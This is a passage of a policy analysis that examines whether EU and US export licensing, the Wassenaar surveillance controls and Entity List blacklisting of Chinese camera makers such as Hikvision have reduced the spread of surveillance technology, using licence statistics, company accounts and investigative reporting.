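A component is easy to replace if several companies sell a substitute that the buyer can install without redesigning the rest of the system. Ordinary cameras and servers are usually easy to replace. Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, says that any of its hardware that Geedge reused was off-the-shelf equipment with no special capability. Thales said that Geedge's software could work without Thales's product, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Both companies have an interest in playing down their role, but if they are right, blocking those components would have caused only a short delay.

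Facial recognition software is also fairly easy to replace, at least for a large customer. Moscow already uses algorithms from several companies, so losing one would not shut down the system. The human work of training an algorithm is also cheap and widely available. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that NtechLab and Tevian, another supplier to Moscow, had used Toloka, an online platform with a Dutch parent company, to pay people pennies for this work. Some evidence suggested that this continued after sanctions.

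Advanced chips are much harder to replace because few companies can make them. This is one reason the United States has restricted chip sales to Chinese camera makers. But chips are small, easy to resell and useful for years, so a buyer can stockpile them or go through an intermediary. A control on chips may therefore have a low replacement rate but also a low blocking rate. Sellers of less specialised hardware may not know who ends up with it either. Niagara told Amnesty International that "oftentimes we do not know the end customers", according to Inkstick.

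Skilled support is harder to get through a reseller than equipment. In the past, an internet provider might have bought a standard filtering program, loaded a list of banned websites and left it alone. An interviewee told The Globe and Mail that companies like Geedge instead send a team to install the system on the provider's network. A customer that loses such a team may keep the equipment but struggle to update or repair it. Withdrawing support can therefore weaken a system that a government already has, while a ban on new shipments may not do so for years.

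How long that lasts depends on whether another company can provide the same service. Pakistan found one in Geedge, which has sold similar systems to at least three other governments. InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that analysed the leaked documents, warns that this kind of surveillance technology is becoming a commodity. If so, a supplier that is hard to replace today may have several competitors within a few years, and a control on that supplier will gradually lose its effect.

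## Export licences for surveillance technology

An export licence lets the seller's government examine a sale before the goods leave the country. European and American licensing rules cover equipment that intercepts calls or breaks into phones much better than they do facial recognition and street cameras. Refusals are rare even for goods that need a licence. EU governments granted 293 licences for "cyber-surveillance items" in 2024 and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

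### From application to shipment

Suppose a European company wants to sell a phone interception system to another country's interior ministry. The company first classifies the system by comparing its technical features with a control list. The EU's list has more than 1,800 dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. If the system is on the list, the company applies to its national licensing authority. If it isn't, the company can usually ship it without applying, so the authority may never review an unlisted product.

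The authority then considers whether the buyer is likely to use the system to abuse human rights. The preamble to the European Union's current export regulation (2021) asks authorities to consider in particular the risk of internal repression and serious human rights violations. The regulation also refers to the EU's older common rules on arms exports, which tell governments to refuse a licence where there is a "clear risk" of such use. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that a duty to "consider" a country's record is too weak to stop harmful sales.

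American officials review licence applications case by case under the *Crime control and detection* section of the Export Administration Regulations. They generally favour approval unless there is civil disorder in the region or a risk that the buyer will use the goods to abuse human rights.

The authority also checks who will operate the system and whether the buyer might pass it on. These checks are harder when a local contractor places the order, as happened with some of Pakistan's internet equipment, because the application may name the contractor rather than the agency that will do the monitoring.

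The authority can then approve the sale, sometimes with conditions, or refuse it. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user, while a global licence can cover several products and destinations. The Bulgarian licences described below were valid for only a year, so the authority could review the customer again if the company reapplied.

After shipment, authorities mainly check whether the exporter followed the rules. In 2024, EU governments carried out 1,353 compliance audits, recorded 270 infringements and imposed 144 penalties across all dual-use goods. An audit can show that a company shipped what its licence allowed, but is unlikely to show whether the police later used the system to track a journalist.

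### The 2013 Wassenaar additions

Most surveillance entries on these lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013, after it emerged that security forces in North Africa were using European products, its members added controls on two kinds of surveillance technology, intrusion software and network surveillance systems. Intrusion software gives an operator secret access to a phone or computer. Network surveillance systems analyse and index internet traffic on a telecommunications carrier's network, so that an operator can search for a particular person or map who communicates with whom.

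Neither addition covers a camera network or a face-matching program. Even for internet equipment, surveillance is hard to separate from ordinary security. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the example of deep packet inspection, which examines data as it crosses a network. The technique has many legitimate cybersecurity uses, but some surveillance tools also depend on it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is not legally binding, and each government decides whether and how to enforce its list. New entries need unanimous agreement, so Russia, as a member, can block them. The EU has partly worked around this. Its 2025 list update dealt partly with risks on which the international groups could not agree unanimously but EU members could (University of Liège, 2025). The EU could add surveillance products in the same way.

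### The EU's catch-all control

Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021, added a catch-all control for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. It defines cyber-surveillance items as products "specially designed" for secretly watching people through data in computer and telecommunications systems.

The control in Article 5 can apply in three ways. A licensing authority can tell a company that a customer may intend to use its product for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and the company then needs a licence. If the company discovers such a plan through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Countries can also extend the control to cases where the company only suspects such a use. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes these national measures.

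The second route depends on a company reporting evidence that could lose it a sale. Human Rights Watch points out that this is against the company's interest and that the regulation does not require exporters to look for risks. The German export authority warns companies in a leaflet that "passivity does not protect", but a company that asks few questions will still find fewer problems to report.

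The European Commission published guidelines for exporters in October 2024. Under these guidelines, facial recognition that can monitor or analyse stored video "could fall within the scope" of the definition, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2024). Video surveillance systems and cameras that film people in public spaces fall outside it, according to Mondaq's *EU's New Export Due Diligence Guidelines*. Human Rights Watch, however, reports that the guidelines include video surveillance as an example of unlisted technology that may need vigilance.

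Excluding ordinary cameras fits the regulation's wording better, because they film the street directly instead of taking data from a telecommunications system. The regulation could cover facial recognition software, but only if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. A vendor can argue that its software has many uses that are not covert, such as finding missing children or checking identities. A European company selling a safe city system could therefore often conclude that it does not need a licence.

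The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation by September 2026. Human Rights Watch wants the Commission to use the evaluation to strengthen the rules on due diligence and public reporting.

### American rules and the 2024 proposal

The United States requires licences for "crime control and detection" equipment sold to certain countries. The list includes polygraphs, electronic tags and police fingerprint systems, but not equivalent systems for faces. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing, explains in *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment* that it wants to control systems that can compare prints within seconds against a database of potentially millions.

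Since October 2020, officials have also applied the human rights test to goods that need a licence for almost any other reason, such as national security. The test has no effect on products that don't need a licence. An Associated Press investigation found that both Republican and Democratic administrations had helped American firms export servers, cloud services, analytics and biometrics that Chinese police used for surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network, report shows*.

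In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed to close part of this gap with three measures:

- A licence requirement for facial recognition systems. It would not apply to unlocking a phone or car, or to software that only detects that a person is present.
- A licence requirement for any item on the Commerce Control List, the main American list of controlled goods, when the exporter knows that it is for police or other security bodies in countries under a US arms embargo, countries under a broader US embargo, or state sponsors of terrorism.
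- Limits on the help that Americans could give to particular foreign security bodies named on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the facial recognition measure was for systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the proposed list entry was broader, covering "facial recognition systems" apart from the exclusions. A program that compares one suspect's photograph with a police database would seem to fall under the entry, although it does not scan crowds.

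The second measure would have covered more products but fewer countries. It would have applied to China, for example, but not to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, because neither is under a US arms embargo. The third might have been the hardest for buyers to get around, since skilled support is harder to replace than ordinary hardware.

None of this appears to have become law. Base's *ECCN 3A981* shows that, as of June 2026, the relevant entry still mentioned fingerprints but not faces. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a proposal to add and remove crime-control items. The article gives no rule number, so this may not be the July 2024 proposal. The department's 2026 agenda, as summarised in the firm's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among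 Rules on DOC Docket*, has no rule on facial recognition. It lists a control on telecommunications network surveillance as a long-term action, on which the department expects no move within a year.

Coverage in 2026 therefore looks roughly like this:

| Product | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Phone interception equipment | Listed | Needs a licence |
| Police fingerprint databases | Not a listed cyber-surveillance type | On the crime-control list |
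| Facial recognition software | Possibly, through the catch-all | Not on the crime-control list |
| Ordinary street cameras | Outside the cyber-surveillance definition | Not on the crime-control list |

An unlisted product may still need an American licence if the buyer is on the Entity List or in an embargoed country.

### Licences granted and refused

The European Commission received figures on 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations in 2024. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. That leaves about 23 for everything else, so few can have been for facial recognition.

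| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The Commission calls the number of licences "rather stable", although it fell by 11 per cent. The 2024 decisions add up to 306, 14 fewer than the applications. The report doesn't explain the difference, but some companies may have withdrawn their applications, and some decisions may have come the following year.

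Authorities seem to refuse licences for cyber-surveillance technology slightly more often than for other dual-use goods. In 2024, they reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences for these other goods, so they refused at most 2.6 per cent of applications for individual licences. At that rate, they would have refused about eight cyber-surveillance applications instead of 13. Five extra refusals are too few to show that the human rights test is much stricter in practice.

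The totals are also incomplete. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied cyber-surveillance data for 2022 and 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, and Sweden withheld some figures on secrecy grounds. The Commission publishes the types of item and the destinations separately, and gives approvals and refusals only as EU totals. A reader therefore cannot tell whether an application to sell to a particular country was for interception systems, for example, or whether an authority approved it.

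The Commission says this format protects exporters' confidentiality, because so few companies sell these products that detailed figures could identify them. The concern is real, but the regulation calls for information on items, destinations and decisions, and Human Rights Watch argues that the Commission could publish these together without naming any company.

### Approvals for governments with a record of abuse

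Because the EU totals don't show individual sales, Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to licensing authorities in all 27 member states. Seven countries supplied data, and eight authorities said they had reported no such exports. The other 12 requests failed, including those to France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among Europe's largest exporters of this technology.

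The replies showed that Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Security researchers had already documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and civil society. Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023, although Rwandan authorities had used the spyware Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Both countries approved the exports after the 2021 regulation took effect.

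The Polish government says it did apply a human rights test. Its economic development ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had examined whether the equipment could be misused and found no such risk. The ministry may have known something reassuring about the Rwandan agency that bought it, but the data do not identify that agency, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was reasonable.

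Leaked or published licence documents can provide some of these details. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) describes records from 2018 to 2023 for Circles, a surveillance company in Bulgaria affiliated with the maker of Pegasus. The records list licences for 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, El Salvador, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The customers included intelligence services, police forces and private companies. The products included software for intercepting calls remotely, a system for locating phone users, and portable devices that capture data from nearby phones.

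Some of these licences predate the 2021 regulation, so not all of them are failures of the current rules. A licence doesn't prove that the company shipped anything. Human Rights Watch says it does not know whether Circles used the licences, and Circles did not reply to its questions. The documents do show that Bulgarian officials were willing to approve sales to these countries. Bulgaria's economy minister said the ministry had "zero tolerance for abuses". The European Commission said member states alone were responsible for licensing decisions.

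### Why refusals do not measure prevented purchases

The number of purchases the EU rules prevented could be lower or higher than the 13 refusals in 2024. Some refused buyers will have found another supplier, and others might have cancelled the purchase anyway, but some companies probably never applied because they expected a refusal.

Suppose again that four in five blocked buyers find a replacement. The 13 refusals would then prevent about three purchases:

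13 × (1 − 0.80) = 2.6.

If the rules also discouraged 50 companies from applying, and their customers found replacements at the same rate, the total would be about 13:

(13 + 50) × (1 − 0.80) = 12.6.

The number of discouraged companies is invented, and nobody has published a real one. The official figures would show 13 refusals in both cases. The fall from 20 refusals to 13 therefore has at least two explanations. Authorities may have become more lenient, or companies may have learned not to apply for licences they were unlikely to get.

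The official figures leave out sales of uncontrolled goods. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that EU countries recorded no licence applications for forensic tools in 2024. Yet trade data show that the Swedish company MSAB, which sells tools for extracting data from locked phones, has exported them to India every year since 2023. The Swedish authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the definition because their makers did not specially design them for covert surveillance.

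Researchers could test the EU rules by checking whether licences for countries with records of abuse fell more after September 2021 than licences for other countries. Neither the Commission's annual report nor the two Human Rights Watch investigations makes this comparison. Human Rights Watch concludes that the Commission's figures are too weak to show whether the rules are meeting their human rights aims.

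The Bulgarian records might allow a small test because they cover years before and after the change. But one country's licences would be weak evidence about Europe as a whole, and they would still measure permission to sell rather than adoption.

### Arguments for and against licensing

A government that licenses exports can delay a shipment, ask for more information about the customer or refuse to renew a licence after reports of abuse. These powers give it some leverage over the sale, especially when the buyer depends on the seller for regular updates.

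Licensing also creates records. Human Rights Watch could name Circles' products and their destinations only because the company had needed permission to export them. Companies that sell street cameras that don't need a licence leave no comparable records, so journalists have to rely on leaks, tenders and press releases. Although licensing records don't stop a sale, they make it possible to hold officials responsible for approving it.

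Export controls also let a government avoid contributing to abuses, which is a good reason to have them even if they don't reduce adoption. The American crime-control rules aim both to deter abuses and to "distance the United States" from them. A government may reasonably refuse to help a secret police force even if a Chinese company will make the same sale. But someone who supports controls only as a way to reduce surveillance needs evidence that buyers don't go elsewhere.

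Companies mostly object to controls based on lists of products. When the American government asked in 2020 about controls on facial recognition and other surveillance technology, 11 of the 22 public comments preferred controls on particular uses and users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters argued that many of these products are widely available and have harmless uses, such as facial recognition that can start a car or improve airport security. They also warned that a list could go out of date quickly and that broad controls would hold back American innovation.

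The 2024 proposal addressed some of these objections by excluding personal devices and access to buildings, and by adding a control based on the user. With a user-based control, officials don't have to predict which product a repressive police force will want next, but a seller may not know who the final customer is, as with Niagara in Pakistan. A list of controlled products works better when the product is specialised, like a phone interception system.

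Security researchers had a stronger objection to the 2013 entry on intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement it in 2015, researchers warned that the wording would also cover tools for finding and fixing software flaws. A researcher might have needed a licence to send details of a flaw to a foreign software company. The department dropped that version, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyberattacks. The United States published its rule in 2021, eight years after the agreement. The researchers were right about the draft, and the exemptions show that governments can fix an overbroad rule, though slowly.

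### A voluntary code between exporting countries

Refusing a sale achieves little if another country approves it. The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States helped launch at the first Summit for Democracy in December 2021, was meant to get governments to act together. Its main product is the March 2023 *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). In it, the subscribing states also recognise that the police have legitimate uses for these technologies.

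The code is voluntary and non-binding, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023). States that join promise to keep their export laws "appropriate and updated", but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) reported that in June 2023 they had not yet settled which goods the code covered. The Pall Mall Process, a separate international effort, deals specifically with commercial hacking tools.

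Another law firm, Thompson Hine, lists 24 subscribers, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The list does not include China or Israel, both important suppliers of surveillance technology, or Poland, which licensed the interception systems for Rwanda.

Bulgaria is one of the code's subscribers. Circles' licence records run to 2023, the year of the code, but Human Rights Watch does not say which licences Bulgaria granted after March that year. If the records showed that Bulgaria stopped approving sales to countries such as Azerbaijan after subscribing, that would be some evidence that the code had an effect. Circles remains registered to export from Bulgaria, and the economy ministry's website lists it as holding export licences for 2023 to 2028.

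## Blacklisting camera and facial recognition makers

Most export licensing rules depend on the product, but the US Commerce Department can also restrict sales of any product to a particular company by putting that company on the Entity List. In October 2019 the department listed five leading Chinese makers of cameras and facial recognition software: Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. American firms then sold much less technology for Chinese surveillance. But Hikvision's overseas revenue has more than doubled since it was listed, and there is no good evidence that the listings led other governments to adopt less surveillance.

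### What an Entity List entry restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 Chinese organisations, 20 of them police bodies in Xinjiang and eight of them companies, and linked them to the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in the region. Anyone sending them items covered by American export rules, including some foreign-made goods with American parts, now needs a licence. Officials refuse these licences by default, but consider a few goods case by case, such as protective equipment against chemical agents.

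An American firm therefore needs a licence to sell Hikvision a processor, but a Kenyan police force does not need one to buy a Hikvision camera. The Entity List does not stop Americans from buying the camera either, although other rules may. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, distinguish the Entity List from several other American blacklists, which people often confuse with it:

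| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on a Kenyan buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending US-controlled items to the firm | None directly |
| Treasury investment list | Americans' investment in the firm's shares and bonds | None directly |
| Asset freeze | The firm's access to US assets and dollar payments | Paying the firm becomes harder |
| Federal procurement ban | Purchases by US government agencies | None |
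| Import and sales ban | Sales inside the United States | None |

The procurement ban came before the Entity List entries, in Section 889 of a defence law that the president signed in August 2018. The ban generally stops federal agencies from buying video surveillance equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and three other Chinese companies, although agencies can obtain waivers, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against selling or importing Hikvision and Dahua equipment, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *The US Bans Huawei, ZTE Telecommunications Equipment Sales Over Chinese Spying Fears*.

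Other governments have made similar decisions. Britain told its departments in 2022 to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites, and Australia began removing them from government buildings in 2023. In 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business.

These measures overlap, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. By the end of 2021, for example, the US Treasury had also put Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on its investment list.

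### Hikvision's sales and profits

Hikvision is the easiest of the five companies to follow because it publishes detailed accounts. The table uses its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), *2019 Annual Report* (2020) and *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The regional figures for 2019 come from a Hikvision results summary, and those for 2018 are calculated from the growth rates in that summary.

| Billions of yuan | 2018 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
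|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 49.8 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| From China | 35.6 | 41.4 | 60.6 | 58.2 |
| From overseas | 14.2 | 16.2 | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| Net profit | 11.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| Net profit as a share of revenue | 22.8% | 21.5% | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| Research spending as a share of revenue | 9.0% | 9.5% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hikvision's overseas revenue grew by 111 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Some of this growth came from newer businesses, such as robots and smart-home devices. Excluding them, the company earned 27.2 billion yuan abroad in 2025, 68 per cent more than its entire overseas revenue in 2019.

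Hikvision's profits grew much more slowly than its sales. As a share of revenue, net profit fell by about six percentage points between 2019 and 2025, while research spending rose by about three, so extra research could explain up to half of the fall. The listing may have forced Hikvision to spend more on replacing American technology, but research spending was already rising, from 7.6 per cent of revenue in 2017 to 9.0 per cent in 2018, a bigger jump than in the year of the listing.

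To judge the effect on overseas sales, we could try using Hikvision's Chinese sales as a comparison. In 2019, overseas revenue grew by 14.4 per cent and Chinese revenue by 16.2 per cent. Over the next six years they grew by an average of 13.3 and 5.8 per cent a year. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(13.3 − 14.4) − (5.8 − 16.2) = +9.3 percentage points a year.

China is probably a poor comparison, because demand there weakened for other reasons. Otherwise, the comparison would imply that the listing and the foreign bans increased Hikvision's overseas growth, which is hard to believe. Hikvision's sales to the Chinese public sector fell by 16 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A shortage of American parts is unlikely to be the main cause of that fall, since it should have hurt overseas sales too.

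Uniview, another Chinese camera maker, would be a better comparison because the United States did not blacklist it until December 2024. If Uniview's overseas sales grew much faster than Hikvision's in the five years before that, the restrictions probably reduced Hikvision's sales, though some of the gap could come from buyers switching from Hikvision to Uniview.

Hikvision's recent results show no sign of serious trouble. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 11.8 per cent from a year earlier and its net profit rose 36.4 per cent. The company has also changed what it sells. Robots, car electronics, thermal cameras and other newer businesses brought in 27.5 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and it launched hundreds of products that use large AI models.

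### The other listed companies

Corrigan (2024) told a US congressional commission that Hikvision and Dahua were still the world's two largest providers of digital surveillance equipment by revenue.

The three software companies had more trouble raising money. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share sale in December 2021 when the Treasury put it on the investment list, but completed the sale later that month. It has since moved from city surveillance towards generative AI, which brought in most of its revenue by 2024. Yitu and Megvii applied to sell shares in Shanghai but withdrew their applications, Yitu in 2021 and Megvii in 2024. American restrictions may have contributed, but all three companies had also made large losses, which would worry investors anyway.

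To measure the effect on Chinese firms in general, Albertson and colleagues compared 149 firms on the Entity List with similar firms that the United States had not listed, or had not listed yet, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. On average, a listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent and employment by 33 per cent over the next five years. The fall in revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth. Profit and solvency did not clearly change, so the typical firm seems to have shrunk but survived. However, the study included only firms with at least three years of accounts after the listing, so it would tend to miss any that closed quickly.

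These averages clearly don't apply to Hikvision. If the listing had cut its revenue by 82 per cent by 2024, it would otherwise have earned

92.5 ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 514 billion yuan,

almost nine times its 2019 revenue. The typical firm in the study was also far smaller. Average revenue before listing was 700 million yuan, with a standard deviation of 534 million, whereas Hikvision earned 49.8 billion in 2018. Just one value that large among the study's 763 observations would raise the standard deviation above 1.7 billion. Albertson and colleagues must therefore have left out Hikvision's figures for those years or capped them. The study is good evidence that the Entity List can damage a small or medium-sized firm, but says little about the largest camera makers.

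### Patents and research

Studies disagree about whether the Entity List slows innovation at Chinese firms. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched firms on the list with others that had similar patent records. Listing reduced the number of patents a firm applied for by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent when frequently cited patents counted for more.

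The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After they were listed, firms generally had fewer American co-inventors per patent and more from advanced Asian economies. Firms that already had the most valuable patents in their industry saw a smaller decline, so the effect on a market leader like Hikvision was probably smaller than average.

*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that, among companies on the Chinese stock market between 2017 and 2022, those placed on the Entity List filed more patents and put more resources into research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity (research spending relative to firm size) rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after a firm was blacklisted, partly because of government subsidies, and rose more at state-owned firms. By contrast, Hayakawa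 and Yang found no increase in research spending or intensity in data from 2015 to 2022, although blacklisted firms' total assets fell.

The findings on patents and research can both be right, because a firm may spend more on research and get less from it. Replacing an American component with a Chinese one takes money and engineers, even if the new product is no better than the old one. Research intensity can also rise without any extra research. If it is measured against revenue, a 14 per cent fall in revenue raises it by about 16 per cent.

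None of the five studies gives separate results for surveillance companies. Patents are also an indirect measure of progress, so we cannot conclude from a fall in a company's patents that its software recognises faces less accurately.

### American parts in Chinese surveillance

The best evidence on American technology in Chinese surveillance comes from *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation based on leaked emails, government documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. It reports that American firms supplied technology for nearly every part of the system, including police databases, fingerprint matching and camera networks. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until the United States imposed sanctions.

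Kang found that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after the sanctions and public outrage over Xinjiang. IBM says that in 2019 it ended its business with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor that had worked on a national policing system. But the Entity List was not the only cause of the slowdown. IBM says it had already banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2015. Chinese companies were also learning to make more of the equipment themselves.

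Sales did not stop completely. According to Kang, Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, were still selling cloud software and storage in 2022 to police in Tibet and Xinjiang and to organisations that supplied the police with data. Procurement records show that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese policing systems, and many police forces still have contracts to maintain older American equipment, often through third parties.

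These sales were not necessarily illegal, and Dell says it follows export rules. The 2019 rule named police bodies in Xinjiang but none in Tibet or the rest of China. An unlisted police force can often buy an ordinary American server without a licence, because the older American ban on exporting police equipment to China does not cover many general-purpose products. Listing more police forces would close part of this gap, but resellers would still make the rule hard to enforce.

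Blacklisting a chip supplier can affect camera makers too. Many cameras used chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that the United States also blacklisted in 2019. Cao and colleagues note that American restrictions cut HiSilicon off from the most advanced chip manufacturers. The NZ Herald reported that Ambarella, an American chip company, then won orders from major customers that had used HiSilicon chips. Those customers could keep making cameras with a different chip.

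### Why recognition software needs few advanced chips

Limits on advanced chips do more to slow the training of large AI models than to stop police from matching faces. Training, which adjusts a model using a very large set of examples, can use many powerful chips for weeks. Once a company has trained a face recognition model, it can copy the software to any number of customers, and each search takes little computing.

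We can estimate how little. A typical program turns each face into a list of about 512 numbers. To compare two faces, it multiplies the matching numbers in their lists and adds up the results. Searching a database of one million people therefore takes

512 × 1,000,000 = 512 million multiplications.

An ordinary laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. If each number takes four bytes, the whole database fits in about two gigabytes of memory.

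A citywide live system needs much more computing power. If 10,000 cameras each pick up five faces a second, and the police check every face against the same database, the system must run 50,000 searches a second, which takes about 26 trillion multiplications. Specialised chips do this faster and more cheaply, which helps explain why Moscow's suppliers used Nvidia's. But a police force without them could check fewer faces, search a shorter watchlist or use more of the weaker chips.

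Newer surveillance products need more computing power. Using a large AI model to search video for a written description, such as a man in a red coat leaving a bag, takes far more computation per frame than ordinary face matching. Chip controls could therefore slow this kind of surveillance more.

The effect of blacklisting depends on enforcement and on American policy, which has recently become less strict. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports a House committee's finding that the government approved these sales within six months. Some of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon says have links to the Chinese military. Hikvision still faces a presumption of refusal, but approvals on this scale make advanced chips easier to find in China, and some could reach blacklisted companies through resellers.

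### Purchases in countries with bans

Procurement bans restrict the buyer directly, so they should reduce purchases from the banned companies more than the Entity List does. Even so, The Intercept (2021) and IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, found that some American agencies kept buying banned equipment through American resellers. The resellers claimed that the cameras complied with the law, often with little apparent basis.

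It can be hard to tell who made a camera. According to the NZ Herald, the American company Honeywell made cameras to Dahua's designs. Flir, a thermal camera maker that sold $1.45 billion of equipment to the US government between 2014 and 2018, had a licensing deal with Dahua for part of that time. An agency that checks only the brand name could easily miss such links.

Nobody has published a count of Hikvision and Dahua purchases by American agencies before and after the ban, so we can't say how far they fell. The ban probably reduced them substantially, since a federal contractor that breaks it risks losing business. But Section 889 applies to federal agencies, and a city police department spending its own money could still buy the cameras. The 2022 import and sales rules may have mattered more for such buyers because they applied to the whole American market.

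Even perfect compliance would not reduce surveillance in these countries, because an agency that removes a Hikvision camera will usually install one from another company. The bans were meant to stop China from spying through the cameras, and replacing them serves that purpose.

### Adoption by other governments

The Entity List can reduce adoption elsewhere only indirectly, by making the listed companies' products worse, more expensive or harder to get. Hikvision had a lot of room to absorb higher costs. Its overseas gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods and services sold, was 46.5 per cent in 2025. If that cost rose by 10 per cent, Hikvision could keep its prices the same and still have a margin of about 41 per cent.

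Governments in countries without bans have kept buying Chinese equipment. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* lists Hikvision among the leading suppliers in the 2026 survey of 11 African countries. Only a few of the more than 150 countries and regions where Hikvision operates have banned its products, and the company reported rapid growth in developing countries in 2025.

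Hikvision's overseas revenue, however, is only weak evidence about government purchases, because the company also sells to shops, offices and homes. More than 30 per cent of its international revenue comes from sales outside its distributor network, so distributors may handle up to 70 per cent. Cameras sold to distributors could end up with either private businesses or the police.

The trade data can't settle the question either, because they end in 2021. Researchers could extend them and compare governments that had relied on the five listed companies with similar governments that had bought from Europe or Japan. If the first group acquired fewer new systems than the second from all suppliers after 2019, the listing may have reduced adoption.

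### Did the listings meet their aims?

The Commerce Department's stated aim was to help prevent American goods from being used in activities contrary to US foreign policy, not to stop other governments from buying cameras. Supporters of the listings can therefore argue that Hikvision's growth does not matter as long as American companies contribute less to repression in Xinjiang.

By that standard the listings were a partial success. American suppliers ended some important partnerships with Chinese surveillance companies, and Kang's evidence of a slowdown is convincing even without yearly sales figures. But later sales in Xinjiang and the continuing use of American chips show that complicity did not end. The listings also came late, because by 2019 Chinese police already had systems built with American technology, and Chinese companies could develop them further.

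The case that the listings slowed China's development of surveillance technology is weaker. Many listed firms shrank or patented less, and Hikvision might have produced better cameras with free access to American parts. But Hikvision has more than doubled its research spending since 2019, and companies with strong technology of their own seem to have suffered least. At most, the listings probably delayed some products and made others more expensive to develop.

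A third possible aim was to signal disapproval. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the department had used the Entity List against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve US-controlled items. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology responded within days by reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, according to WorldECR (2019).

It is harder to find a government that stopped buying because of the signal. Britain, Australia and Canada later restricted the cameras, but mainly because of the risk of Chinese spying, which was also the reason for the American procurement ban in 2018. They might well have done so even if the United States had never listed the companies over Xinjiang.

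## What sanctions on spyware firms achieved

Spyware makers are much smaller than Hikvision and have faced tougher American restrictions. Their software secretly breaks into a phone, copies its messages and can switch on its microphone. Spyware need not use AI, but it is a useful comparison because pressure on sellers should be most likely to work where governments are the main customers and few firms can make the best products. Sanctions damaged some of these firms, but there is no sign that fewer governments now have spyware.

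*Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or forensic tools for seized phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel.

Regime type matters more for spyware than for AI surveillance. The spyware buyers included 44 autocracies and 30 democracies, or about 49 per cent of all autocracies and 34 per cent of all democracies, based on V-Dem's approximate totals for 2021. For AI surveillance, democracies had the higher rate. Some of the difference may be because the count leaves out hacking tools that governments build themselves, such as those of the US National Security Agency.

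### The American measures and what remains of them

The United States imposed most of the restrictions between 2021 and 2024:

| Date | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Entity List | NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, and Candiru, another Israeli firm |
| March 2023 | Presidential order limiting federal agencies' use of risky commercial spyware | Any vendor |
| July 2023 | Entity List | Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator, and Cytrox, which developed it |
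| March 2024 | Treasury sanctions | Intellexa's network, including its founder, Tal Dilian |
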